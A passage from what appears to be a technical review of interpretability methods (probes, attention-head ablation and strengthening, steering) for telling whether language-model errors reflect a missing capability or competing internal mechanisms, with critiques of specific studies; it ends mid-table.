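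In 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate although the model hadn't generated it once in 1,000 attempts. Under a stricter test, which also required a generation probability below 1 percent and no correct answer in any wording among the attempts, the figure was 7.2 percent. Repeated sampling would hardly ever uncover these answers. A model with a 0.3 percent chance of giving an answer on each attempt would miss it in all 1,000 only about 5 percent of the time.

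The 9 percent figure calls for some caution because all the wrong candidates came from the model's own samples, while in these cases the true answer came from a database. The probe could be responding to some difference between the two sources, such as the form of a name. This doesn't seem very likely, because the probe learned from correct answers that the model had generated, which should if anything make it favour typical model outputs. But it would be worth adding false names from the same database that the model also never generates, and checking that the probe ranks them low.

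A larger difficulty in using this result to diagnose errors is that the probe reads activations from a run in which the model has been given the candidate answer. A model may have learned that Volvo Buses makes the B58 in a form that it can retrieve from "Volvo Buses" but not from "B58". It would then recognise the answer, but no pathway would produce it from the question. In this report's terms, the model would have stored the fact but lack the capability to answer that kind of question. So hidden knowledge rules out complete ignorance of the fact, but it doesn't establish that pathways competed when the model answered.

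### Knowledge that is already in the logits

Sometimes an answer seems hidden only because nobody has looked at the logits. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logical arguments, half of them valid, and asked whether each conclusion followed. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50 percent. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96.

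Villuri and colleagues then subtracted the logit for "NO" from the logit for "YES". This difference was always positive, which is why the model always answered "YES", but it was usually larger for valid conclusions. Without a probe, it separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89. The model had mostly computed the right verdicts, but a constant bias towards "YES" outweighed them. Subtracting a constant, estimated on other types of argument, from the difference raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. In an 8-billion-parameter model of the same family, the probe's AUC (0.99) was barely higher than that of the logits (0.98).

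This resembles pathway competition, with a rival that ignores the content of the question. Comparing the probe with the logits can help to tell such cases apart:

| Logit difference | Probe | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Separates right from wrong | Separates right from wrong | The model computes the verdict, but a constant bias hides it |
| Close to chance | Separates right from wrong | The verdict is inside the model but does not reach the output |
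| Close to chance | Close to chance | The probe finds no verdict, as one would expect if the capability is absent |

To check that the method doesn't always find hidden knowledge, Villuri and colleagues gave the model descriptions of an ant's path on a grid and asked whether the ant ended at a stated position. On long paths, the logits had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so the probe found almost no hidden knowledge. On short paths, which the model could partly follow, the logits had an AUC of 0.59 and the probe 0.70.

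Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge was already in the output logits. This is convincing for yes-or-no judgements, but a constant bias can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found. Gekhman's team compared candidate answers to the same question, so adding the same amount to every score would leave the ranking, and therefore K, unchanged. The best of the three output-based scores they tried was the probability that the model would judge a candidate correct, and it accounts for Llama's small gap. Nobody can test every output-based score, so a better one could shrink the gap further.

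### Ruling out other reasons for a high score

A probe can score well because of something in the questions, in the candidates or in the probe itself, so researchers need several controls.

One control retrains the probe on random labels, after which it should do no better than chance on new items. A *control task* is harder to pass because its labels are arbitrary but consistent, so "Paris" has the same meaningless label wherever it appears. If the probe learns these labels, it can memorise, and only the difference between its score on the real task and its score on the control task counts as evidence.

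Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, used a weaker version of this check. They trained a linear readout to find something's category, such as a city's country, and shuffled the labels only in the test data. Across four models, average accuracy fell from 0.74–0.84 to below 0.02, so the readout wasn't just choosing common categories. But any accurate readout would fail against shuffled labels, so the check can't show whether the accuracy came from the model or from the readout's own training.

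The wrong candidates also have to be plausible and of the same type as the right one. If the right answer were "Volvo Buses" and the wrong candidates were colours, a probe could succeed by recognising companies. Even if the wrong candidates were companies, it might learn which answers are likely instead of which are true. Gekhman and colleagues therefore used wrong answers that the model had generated. They also trained the probe mostly on questions the model could answer, pairing the model's correct answer to each question with a wrong one. Otherwise the probe might have learned to tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, which is only an error signal.

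Villuri and colleagues also built 73 false conclusions from essentially the same words as the true ones, and the probe still reached an AUC of 0.90 on them. On the main test, a baseline that compared only word overlap reached an AUC of 0.76. In the grid task, every false position was the true end of some other path, so the candidate position alone gave no clue to whether it was correct.

A text-only baseline is important because it can predict correctness surprisingly well. When models wrote free-form answers, ten features of the answer text predicted correctness at least as well as Villuri and colleagues' probes. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work in which superficial patterns in the questions explained much of the accuracy of correctness probes. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) therefore includes a baseline built from the words and lengths of the question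 and answer.

Simple probes are safer than large ones, because a large probe may solve the problem itself. A probe that can read 327 and 471 and add them would get the right total from a model that never added anything. Sun and colleagues tested for this at layer 5 of 26, where a small neural network used as a probe could read most digits of the two numbers with 95 to 100 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe couldn't predict the total well until much later layers. If the probe were doing the addition, it should have succeeded as soon as both numbers were readable. Even so, Sun and colleagues think the probes are more likely refining partial, noisy information about the right answer than reading a clean copy of it.

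Finally, the training and test questions must not share facts. A random split can put "Who is A married to?" in the training set and "Who is B married to?" in the test set, where the first reveals the answer to the second. Gekhman and colleagues removed such overlaps. Sakata and colleagues split by region, training on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on Asia and Africa. Villuri and colleagues held out one whole type of argument at a time. They also chose the layer without looking at results on the held-out type, since the best of many layers may score well there by chance.

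### When a probe finds nothing

A failed probe is weak evidence that information is absent, because the information may be there in a form the probe can't read. One of Sun and colleagues' probes predicted the digit as a weighted sum of the activations, rounded to the nearest whole number, and it failed at every layer. It could work only if the digits lay in order along a straight line, but Gemma arranges them roughly in a circle. A probe that read the angle on that circle worked well, and so did another linear probe that had a separate list of weights for each digit. A researcher who had tried only the straight-line probe might have concluded that the model didn't represent the answer.

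The choice of label can have the same effect. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75 percent accurate. When researchers changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99 percent. The model had represented the board all along, but to get from "mine" to "black", a probe must also take account of whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine the two. The survey also lists cases in which researchers found spirals or concentric rings instead of straight directions.

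The probe may also be in the wrong place. In Villuri and colleagues' small model, the verdict was barely readable up to layer 4 but easily readable from layer 16. Trying more layers, positions and types of probe makes the researcher less likely to miss the answer. But each attempt is another chance for a probe to succeed by luck, and a more powerful probe is more likely to compute the answer instead of reading it from the model.

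Testing the probe on questions the model answers correctly helps to interpret its failures on questions the model gets wrong. If the probe can't detect the right answer in the first group, its failure in the second doesn't show whether the model computed it. If the probe detects the answer reliably in the first group but never in the second, that is evidence that the model did not compute the answer for the questions it got wrong, though it might if they were worded differently.

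### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Suppose a probe passes all these controls and decodes the right answer from the model's activations on questions the model gets wrong. The researcher then has to change those activations to find out whether that information also pushes the output towards the right answer, as a competing pathway must.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions wrongly, so it called true statements "False" and false ones "True". A probe could still separate true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. To find out what the probe was detecting, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary (here, 16,384 features).

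They listed the features that lined up best with the probe's weights, and separately listed the features to which the model's choice between "True" and "False" was most sensitive. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing 16 features that were on both lists changed 13 percent of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27 percent. Removing an equal number of features that were only on the probe's list changed 6 percent, and removing random features changed 1 percent.

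So a probe can rely on features that have little effect on the model's answer, though the contrast is weaker than these figures suggest. When Tiwari and colleagues made the lists from half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features changed 12 percent of answers and the probe-only features changed 8.5 percent. A different selection, which also considered how strongly each feature was active, changed 18 percent. The main problem was therefore picking features only by their alignment with the probe. The experiment covered only one layer of one model.

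The direction of the changes matters more for diagnosing errors than the number of changed answers. In one run with 800 statements, removing the shared features turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way. Factual accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. The features affected the output, but removing them pushed the model towards "False" whether or not that was right.

A study of images shows that information can also be causally important where a probe reads it poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count up to ten objects. This kind of model cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. A further token, called CLS, collects information from the patches for the final answer. Huang and Chang compared probes with activation patching:

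| Activations | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the model's count? |
|---|---|---|
| Object patches, middle layers | Poorly | Yes |
| Object patches, final layers | Over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS token, middle layers | Over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS token, final layers | Over 90% accuracy | Yes |

For example, they copied an object's middle-layer activations from an image with two objects onto the same object in an image with one. The model's count changed from one to two, although the patched object was present in both images. A probe could barely decode the count from those activations.

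The paper's tentative explanation is that attention still moves information from the object patches to the CLS token in the middle layers. Changing the CLS token in those layers has little effect, because later layers write the count into it again. By the final layers, the object patches contain the count, but the model no longer uses that copy. The model's accuracy was 100 percent, so these mismatches don't indicate errors. A researcher who found the same pattern in a model that had answered wrongly could easily mistake a normal leftover copy of the answer for a suppressed pathway.

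Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested whether models use a signal of their own correctness. They trained probes to predict whether one model would answer a problem correctly, and the probes were right 66 percent of the time when applied to other models. When Usama and Chang removed the part of the activations that best predicted correctness, only 1.5 percent of answers changed. They take this as evidence that the models encode correctness but hardly use it.

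This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 percent of the time, so the probes had found only a faint signal. The 1.5 percent also comes from five problems, the only ones that all 14 models in the main group had solved. If each model was tested on all five, 1.5 percent is about one answer out of 70. On a wider set of 224 problems, 5.5 percent of answers changed. The probe was also trained to detect an error signal, and a model could compute the right answer without using any sign that it was right.

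Yadav and colleagues tried adding to the signal instead of removing it, by shifting LLaDA-8B's activations by different amounts along the direction their correctness probe used. The shift moved the probe's score as intended but didn't measurably change the right answer's likelihood. Accuracy didn't change either when they had the model generate its answers again under the same shift. The model did become slightly less confident in the answer it had already given, whether that answer was right or wrong, but even the largest shift would lower the answer's probability by less than 1 percent of its value.

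A result like this doesn't show that the model lacks the answer. Sakata and colleagues kept only facts that each model had answered correctly on a multiple-choice test, then tried to steer the model from one category to another. For example, they subtracted a "part of France" direction from the activations for Paris, added a "part of Germany" direction, and counted a success if "Germany" became more probable than "France". With facts about living things, the readout found the right category 90 percent of the time in Llama 3.2 3B, and steering worked 65 percent of the time. In Qwen3 14B, the readout was right 80 percent of the time, but steering worked only 12 percent of the time. Qwen had already answered questions about these facts correctly, so either its answers depended on directions other than the ones the researchers had found, or the shift was too weak to outweigh the effect of the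 rest of the model.

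## Weakening the rival mechanism

The most direct test of pathway competition is to switch off or outweigh the components that push towards the wrong answer, without adding information about the right one. If the model then answers correctly, the rest of it must already have supported that answer in a way that affects its output.

### What a restored answer shows

Suppose the rival components favour the wrong answer by r logits and the rest of the model favours the right one by s. The margin is then

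m = s − r

and the model makes an error when r is larger than s. Switching off the rival leaves a margin of s, so the right answer takes the lead only if s is positive.

Removing one component can change the output of others, so the test measures what the model supports without the rival, which may differ somewhat from what it supported in the original run. Setting a component's output to zero can also create activations that never occurred in training. Replacing the output with its average over many prompts, or with the component's output on another prompt, reduces this problem.

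The intervention also has to remove the rival mechanism's effect without reversing it. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", then asked for Poland's capital. One attention head in Pythia-1.4b strongly promoted the capital learned in training, in this case Warsaw. When they multiplied part of that head's computation by −0.7, reversing its sign, the share of answers naming the city in the prompt rose from 26 to 86 percent, and the share naming the capital learned in training fell from 43 to 4 percent.

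A factor of zero would have removed the head's influence, but a negative factor reverses it, so the head now lowers Warsaw's score. If a test allows only two answers, lowering the wrong answer's score has the same effect as raising the right one's, so even a model with s = 0 would pass.

### Designing a fair test

A model can have hundreds of attention heads, so switching off some of them will improve the score on any given set of questions by chance. Researchers therefore have to choose the heads using one set of questions and test them on another. Huang (2026) did this in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, using GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, and a task of repeating the last word of a four-word list. Huang used 100 prompts to find the five heads whose removal did the most damage, then removed each of them on 100 new prompts. On average, removing one of these heads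 made the right word about 34 percent less probable.

That figure should be compared with the effect of removing random heads, since removing any head may do some damage. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and another 1,000 from the same layers as the chosen ones. Removing a head from these sets made the right word only about 3 and 5 percent less probable on average, and no set had as large an effect as the chosen five. This ablation harmed correct answers, but a test that repairs errors needs the same control, because almost any disturbance will change some answers when the margin is small. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, uses a stricter comparison with a random disturbance of the same size in the same place.

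The program also has to switch off the right component. Huang found existing code that was meant to zero one head but instead zeroed a slice of the layer's output after all the heads' contributions had been mixed. The effects it measured were almost unrelated to those of a correct ablation (a correlation of 0.06), and the two methods shared none of their top five heads.

The intervention should also leave the model's performance on other inputs intact, because a head that competes with the right answer in one task can help produce it in another. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that one head works against the right answer in two rule-following tasks, but that removing it lowers the right answer's logit when the model has to supply antonyms.

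An accuracy score can easily miss such harm. Huang's comparison task was addition, on which GPT-2 small already scored 0 percent, so its accuracy couldn't fall. Accuracy can also hide large changes when a model is doing well. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), replacing one head's output with its average cut the right answer's lead from 3.8 to 1.1 logits in a 160-million-parameter model, but the model still chose correctly 78 percent of the time. The right answer's lead or probability is therefore worth reporting too. When Huang reported such a measure, the evidence that the five heads mattered more for copying than for addition was weak, and it became weaker in a larger rerun.

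Finally, the test has to rule out a general flattening of the model's preferences, which can raise accuracy from zero to 50 percent. Flattening would also lower accuracy on questions the model used to answer correctly. A convincing repair therefore raises accuracy clearly above chance on the failed questions and leaves accuracy on the others nearly unchanged.

An early experiment by Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, met most of these conditions. They asked models to classify short texts after showing them examples with systematically wrong labels. The table shows the average accuracy over 14 datasets for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

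| Components set to zero | After wrong labels | After correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Late attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Late feed-forward layers | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Removing the late attention heads helped, but removing the feed-forward layers from the same part of the network made almost no difference. Halawi and colleagues then used a toy dataset to choose five heads that copied labels from earlier examples. On the 14 other datasets, switching off these five heads closed an average of 39 percent of the performance gap between prompts with wrong labels and prompts with correct labels, and it barely reduced performance when the labels were correct.

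The effect varies between models, though. In GPT-NeoX, removing the late attention heads slightly lowered accuracy after wrong labels, from 45.2 to 44.4 percent. Testing one kind of task also can't show that the heads are useless for others. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) warns that zeroing such heads could damage other abilities, because similar heads help models solve ciphers and add in base 8.

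### Negation

The "bird" error in the first section comes from Zhou and colleagues, who tested the competition explanation by neutralising late attention. They wrote 162 questions in four formats each, giving 648 pairs of prompts. In one pair, for example, one prompt asked for an animal that is an amphibian and the other for an animal that is not. The model had to give the right answer a higher logit than the answer to the opposite prompt, so "dog" needed a higher logit than "frog" when the prompt contained "not".

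Zhou and colleagues neutralised an attention head by letting the last token of the prompt attend only to itself and to the first token, which carries no useful information. The head could no longer bring in anything from the rest of the sentence. These two positions already received 64 to 80 percent of the attention on average, so the restriction should disturb the model less than setting the heads to zero. They neutralised all the heads from a given layer to the end of the network, tried every starting layer, and reported the best result for each model.

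| Model | Plain prompts | Negated prompts | Negated prompts, late attention neutralised | Net share of errors removed | Layers neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 67.8% | 35% | 17–32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 65.4% | 18% | 23–28 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 64.2% | 19% | 28–36 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 66.1% | 33% | 27–42 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 65.9% | 38% | 18–32 |
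| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 68.7% | 32% | 21–32 |

All six are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and each has roughly 7 billion parameters. The word "not" must be affecting their answers, even though their scores on negated prompts are close to the 50 percent expected from guessing between two candidates. A model that ignored "not" would be right on only about 4 to 8 percent of negated prompts, because it would prefer the same candidate in both prompts of a pair and so would get the negated one right only when it got the plain one wrong.

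Zhou and colleagues measure this with sensitivity, the share of pairs in which adding the negation moves the logits towards the correct answer ("dog") and away from the wrong one ("frog"), even if the wrong answer still scores higher. Sensitivity was between 95 and 98 percent in every model, which they take as evidence that the models process negation internally.

However, a much cruder mechanism would produce the same numbers. If the word "not" simply weakened the link between "amphibian" and "frog", the model's preference for "frog" would shrink, which counts as sensitivity. If the preference shrank to nothing, the model would guess and score 50 percent. Zhou and colleagues checked that randomly chosen answer words don't show a comparable shift. This rules out a statistical accident, but not the cruder mechanism, because the model has no strong preference between random words for "not"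 to weaken.

The ablation result is harder to explain this way. Accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64 and 69 percent, clearly above chance. Accuracy on plain prompts stayed close to its original level at the chosen layers, so the intervention didn't erase preferences in general. The remaining parts of the model must favour "frog" after "is an amphibian" and, more often than not, "dog" after "is not an amphibian".

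Even so, Zhou and colleagues chose the best starting layer using the same prompts they report results for. The prompts contain only 162 distinct questions, so chance alone could shift an accuracy by about four percentage points. Picking the best of 28 to 42 layers could explain part of the eight-point gains in the two Qwen models, but it is unlikely to explain the 21-point gain in Mistral. The study has no random ablation for comparison.

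Another possible explanation is that the right answer to a negated question is often the more common word. "Dog" is a more typical animal than "frog", so a model that ignored the negated phrase might still choose "dog". To test this, researchers could measure how often models choose the same answer when the prompt is only "An animal is a". If they chose it about 65 percent of the time, the ablated models might not be processing negation.

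Other results from the study make this less likely. When Zhou and colleagues neutralised attention in a few layers at a time in Llama-3.1, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply around layer 14, rose around layer 17, and changed little at much later layers. A general disturbance wouldn't help at some layers and harm at others. They also converted the output of the middle attention layers directly into word scores, and found that it promoted "solid" after "not gas" and "inland" after "not located near the ocean". A language-model judge found at least one such word in more than 80 percent of the examples. The standard was lenient, since the judge could choose from the top ten words in each of nine layers, but the examples suggest that the model builds a representation of the negated idea.

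Removing too much can also hide a capability. Zhou and colleagues read the answer directly from an intermediate layer, which skips the later feed-forward layers as well as the attention. Accuracy rose by only 2 to 16 points, less than with the other method in every model. Some of the later feed-forward layers promote the right answer, so skipping them removes support for that answer along with the rival mechanism.

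The table also shows that about a third of the negated prompts still produce the wrong answer at the best layer, which is 62 to 82 percent of the original number of errors. Some of these remaining errors may come from rivals in other parts of the network, and some from questions for which the model has no useful computation. Zhou and colleagues conclude that failures on negation don't come from a missing ability. Their evidence supports this for a substantial minority of the errors but doesn't settle the cause of the rest.

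The test also compares only two candidates. If "dog" overtakes "frog", the model's first choice could still be some third word, perhaps another amphibian.

### Strengthening reliable components

A researcher can also strengthen the components that already favour the right answer, instead of weakening the rival. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) did this in *Failure by Interference* with a very simple programming task, closing the brackets in a line of code such as `print(str(str(454`. In the seven models they studied, each run of one to four closing brackets is a single token, so each prompt has one right token and three plausible wrong ones. All seven models did almost perfectly when the line needed one or two brackets. When it needed four, the four GPT-2 models scored 0 percent and Llama2-7b scored 1 percent.

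The method, called RASteer, works as follows:

1. Take the output of each attention head at the last token and convert it directly into logits for the four bracket tokens. The head counts as correct if the right token has the highest logit.
2. Measure how often each head is correct on training prompts that need one, two, three and four brackets. A head passes one of these sub-tasks if it is correct at least 70 percent of the time.
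3. Rank the heads by how many sub-tasks they pass. Break ties with a score that rewards a head for promoting a token when it is right and not when it is wrong.
4. Multiply the outputs of the top heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2, chosen on separate prompts, and test the model on new ones.

In CodeLlama-7b, one head was almost 100 percent correct on all four sub-tasks, while the whole model averaged 96 percent. Most of that difference came from the four-bracket prompts, on which the model scored 87 percent. The head attended mainly to a token relevant to the task, the first function name whose bracket was still open.

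When Rai and colleagues strengthened just ten of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads, its accuracy on prompts that needed three or four brackets rose from 0 to about 100 percent. Strengthening 60 heads brought every model to about 100 percent on every sub-task, except GPT-2 Small on the four-bracket one.

These gains would mean little if the intervention simply promoted longer rows of brackets, since a constant push towards four brackets would fix the four-bracket prompts but break the others. Rai and colleagues therefore used the same heads for all the sub-tasks, and the scores for one and two brackets stayed almost perfect. Part of the change may have been a constant shift that cancelled an existing bias, but a constant shift can't make a model give four different right answers unless its logits already distinguish the four cases.

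This method still differs from removing a rival in an important way. In the notation used above, multiplying the support by a factor α changes the margin to

m = αs − r

which is positive only if α is larger than r/s. With a maximum factor of 2, the method can succeed only if the support is more than half as strong as the rival. Switching off the rival succeeds with any positive support, however weak. So a failure to repair an error by strengthening is less informative than a failure by removal. On the other hand, strengthening works when many components each contribute a little to the wrong answer and there is no single rival to remove. Rai and colleagues think this is the usual situation, because most heads promoted several bracket tokens at once.

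Strengthening also carries a greater risk of building the solution instead of finding it, because the researcher selects heads that produce the right answer on the training prompts. Testing those heads on new prompts is a weaker check than it could be, since all the prompts for a sub-task are identical apart from the three-digit number. The method only has to match four kinds of prompt to four tokens. If each head picked one of the four tokens at random for each kind, one head in 256 would get all four right, or about four of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads. Real heads don't pick at random, but the calculation shows why one perfect head is not conclusive by itself.

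*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a control that would settle this. Researchers would repeat the whole procedure on a network with the same architecture but random weights. If selecting and strengthening ten heads in that network also produced balanced brackets, the method would be creating the ability. Rai and colleagues made a different useful comparison, strengthening heads that activation patching had identified as important for the task. This worked about as well in the larger models, but did little in most of the GPT-2 models, even with 60 heads. In GPT-2 Medium, adding five such heads to a successful set of ten cut accuracy from about 100 to 4 percent. The result therefore depends on which relevant heads are strengthened.

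To check for harm to other abilities, they used HumanEval, a standard test of 164 programming problems. With 20 heads strengthened, CodeLlama solved one fewer problem, Pythia-6.9b one more, and Llama2-7b nine more. The GPT-2 models couldn't solve any of the problems to begin with, so the test couldn't have detected damage in them, including the one with the most dramatic repair.

### Errors that strengthening does not repair

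GPT-2 Small still could not close four brackets. Rai and colleagues compared it with GPT-2 Medium, which also started at 0 percent but reached about 100 percent. Each model had exactly one head that was reliable on four-bracket prompts, and their best heads were similarly good, so they concluded that some unexplored factor must explain the difference. The smaller model may lack part of the computation, or its support may be too weak even when doubled.

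They also tried the method on arithmetic, with two numbers up to 500 and an answer in the same range. The table gives the accuracy before and after they strengthened 30 heads.

| Operation | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-6.9b | Llama3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0% → 0% | 25.4% → 31.7% | 82.3% → 84.3% |
| Subtraction | 0% → 0% | 0% → 2.5% | 87.9% → 88.0% |
| Multiplication | 17.5% → 17.5% | 14.4% → 34.7% | 74.1% → 80.1% |
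| Division | 19.7% → 23.7% | 19.9% → 34.8% | 78.2% → 79.9% |

The method raised GPT-2 XL from 0 to about 100 percent on brackets but left it at 0 percent on addition. Its successes are more credible because it doesn't fix every failure.

GPT-2 XL may well be unable to add, but this result doesn't establish that. The method only amplifies heads that write directly to the output, so it can't correct an error in an earlier step, such as reading the two numbers. Arithmetic also has hundreds of possible answers, so the right one competes with many more alternatives than on the bracket task. The Pythia gains are harder to interpret than those on brackets, because Rai and colleagues ranked the heads on all the training sums together and couldn't require them to work across separate sub-tasks. Still, 20 points on multiplication is far more than guessing among hundreds of numbers would give.

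### What exactly has been restored

A successful intervention shows that the model can produce the right answer, but the researcher may misunderstand how it does so. An experiment by Ortu and colleagues is a good example because two groups have replicated it. In the experiment, GPT-2 nearly always repeated "Google" after a sentence that credited Google with the iPhone. Ortu and colleagues found two attention heads that opposed the repeated word. Switching both off reduced factual answers from 4.1 to 0.7 percent, while multiplying their attention to "Google" by five raised factual answers to about 50 percent. In Pythia-6.9B, adjusting three heads raised factual answers from 30 to about 50 percent.

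Ortu and colleagues describe this as strengthening the mechanism that recalls facts, although they noticed that the heads worked mainly by making "Google" less likely. The heads might recognise false statements and suppress them, or they might suppress any word the model is about to repeat.

In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the heads suppress false statements or repetition in general. They put the true answer in the first sentence of the prompt, as in "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads targeted false statements, strengthening them should not make the models answer "Apple" less often. But the more the heads were strengthened, the less often the models gave the true answer. In GPT-2, it fell below 90 percent of responses at a factor of five and below 70 percent at a factor of ten. In Pythia, it also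 fell below 70 percent at a factor of ten, and the model often produced "the" or "also" instead. The heads evidently suppress repetition, whether the repeated word is true or false. Strengthening random heads in the same layers had little effect at these factors, so the result depends on the particular heads.

It is unclear where the factual answers came from. In 62 percent of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contains the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". With the heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 gave the factual answer to 71 percent of these prompts but only 23 percent of the others. For 45 percent of the others, it gave neither the factual nor the repeated answer.

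So in many cases the intervention stopped GPT-2 from copying one word in the prompt and let it copy another. Some pathway did support "Honda", so there was real competition, but it may not have involved any stored knowledge of who makes the Aviator. In Pythia the difference was much smaller, and factual answers to prompts without the hint rose from about 30 to about 40 percent, which looks more like recall.

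The second replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), found a problem with the selection of facts. The model was supposed to complete each fact correctly without the redefinition, but of the 10,000 prompts for each model, GPT-2 ranked the factual answer first for only 5,179, and Pythia for 9,137. For nearly half of the GPT-2 prompts, then, there was no good evidence that the model had the fact in the first place.

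Dotsinski and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 intervention on a properly filtered set, containing only prompts to which the model originally gave either the factual or the false answer. They also tried a second set, filtered the same way, in which the prompts ended with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", instead of repeating the sentence.

| Prompt | Heads | Factual answer | False answer | Neither |
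|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | Unchanged | 304 | 5,794 | 0 |
| Repeated sentence | Strengthened | 2,722 | 3,177 | 199 |
| Question | Unchanged | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Question | Strengthened | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

With the repeated sentence, strengthening the heads raised factual answers from 5 to 45 percent of all prompts, so the main finding still holds with the better selection. This change removed 2,617 false answers and added 2,418 factual ones. With the question, it removed 1,996 false answers but added only 593 factual ones, and most of the other false answers it removed were replaced by answers that were neither.

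In this second pattern, another answer took the lead when the rival was gone, even though GPT-2 could recall the facts. Dotsinski and colleagues had included only questions that it answered correctly without a false statement before them. The intervention itself must therefore have interfered with recall or led the model to begin its answer with another word. As with probes, a test for a missing capability needs a control group of questions that the model is known to be able to answer. The score also depends on how other answers are treated, since the factual share is 94 percent when only the two expected answers are counted but 64 percent when all prompts are counted.

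Heads that control one kind of fact may also have little effect on another. When Yu and colleagues applied their capital-city intervention to a broader collection of facts, it no longer worked. Remembered answers and answers from the prompt both became less common. The head they had adjusted mostly promoted geographical words. Campregher and colleagues likewise found heads in Pythia-6.9B that supported the factual answer for some categories and the false one for others. Such a head's average effect across all prompts can be close to zero, so a researcher who looks only at averages would miss it.

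The search for a few decisive heads was less successful in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, where Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head that strongly promoted the repeated word. Switching it off, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the factual answer, raised the share of factual answers only from 15 to 22 percent. Yet the model could complete all these facts correctly without the false statement, so it had the capability. The researchers suggest that Llama may spread the competition over more heads, or that their measure of each head's contribution may miss the important ones.

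## Adding support for the right answer, and judging what a rescue proves

Doubling a component's output can't create support for an answer if the component gives it none, but adding a vector to the activations can. In the invented model without the capability, "dog" was 1.5 logits behind "bird". If a researcher adds a vector that raises the logit for "dog" by 2, the model answers "dog", although no part of it combines "cannot" with "fly". The model would also answer "tractor" if a vector raised that logit enough.

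Before treating a rescue as evidence, we have to ask how much of the answer came from the researcher. An *answer-blind intervention* is one the researcher chooses without using the right answer to the test item. An *answer-directed intervention* uses that answer, so it may supply what the model lacked. Researchers usually measure both by the *rescue rate*, which is the share of previously wrong items that the model gets right under the intervention, and compare it with the rate under a control intervention.

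### What each intervention supplies

This table starts with the interventions that supply the least information about the answer.

| Intervention | What the researcher supplies | What a rescue can show |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling components, with the components and factor fixed on other items | A list of components and a number | The model's own signal already favours the right answer |
| Training a few dozen parameters on other items | A few hundred bits | The model had most of the skill, if the skill itself could not fit into so few bits |
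| A general steering vector, averaged over other items | A direction made of thousands of numbers | The model lacked, or underused, something that all the items have in common |
| Activations from a successful wording of the same question | Everything the model computed for that wording, perhaps including the finished answer | The later layers can deliver the answer under the failing wording |
| A push along the right answer's own output direction | The answer | More support at the output would have been enough |

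Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 100,000). A push towards the right answer supplies 17 new bits for each question, so it can produce the right first token for any number of questions, even if the model has no stored information about their answers. Rai and colleagues instead strengthened the same heads for every bracket prompt, which supplied no information specific to any one prompt.

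A general steering vector is also the same for every item, so the test items need a variety of right answers, as with the brackets. Otherwise, a constant push towards one answer could rescue them all. Even with varied answers, the vector may add a step that the model never performed. Suppose a model represents the word "not" but no component uses it to change the answer. A vector that makes the change would correct many errors by supplying the missing step, even though no competing mechanism caused them.

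Where fine-tuning falls on this scale depends on its size and its examples. Training billions of parameters on thousands of examples can teach a model a whole skill, and training on the test questions gives it the answers.

### Pushing the right answer at the output

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested an answer-directed push on eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used 500 questions from PopQA, a collection of short factual questions, with three worked examples in each prompt. They focused on the first token of the right answer and counted a question as a failure if that token didn't have the highest logit among tokens containing a letter or digit. Each model failed on 358 to 426 questions.

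They first checked whether the right answer was readable in the middle layers of the failed runs. It counted as readable if its first token scored higher than those of up to eight answers to other questions of the same type. They used three readers and one control:

| Reader | Failures with a readable answer |
|---|---|
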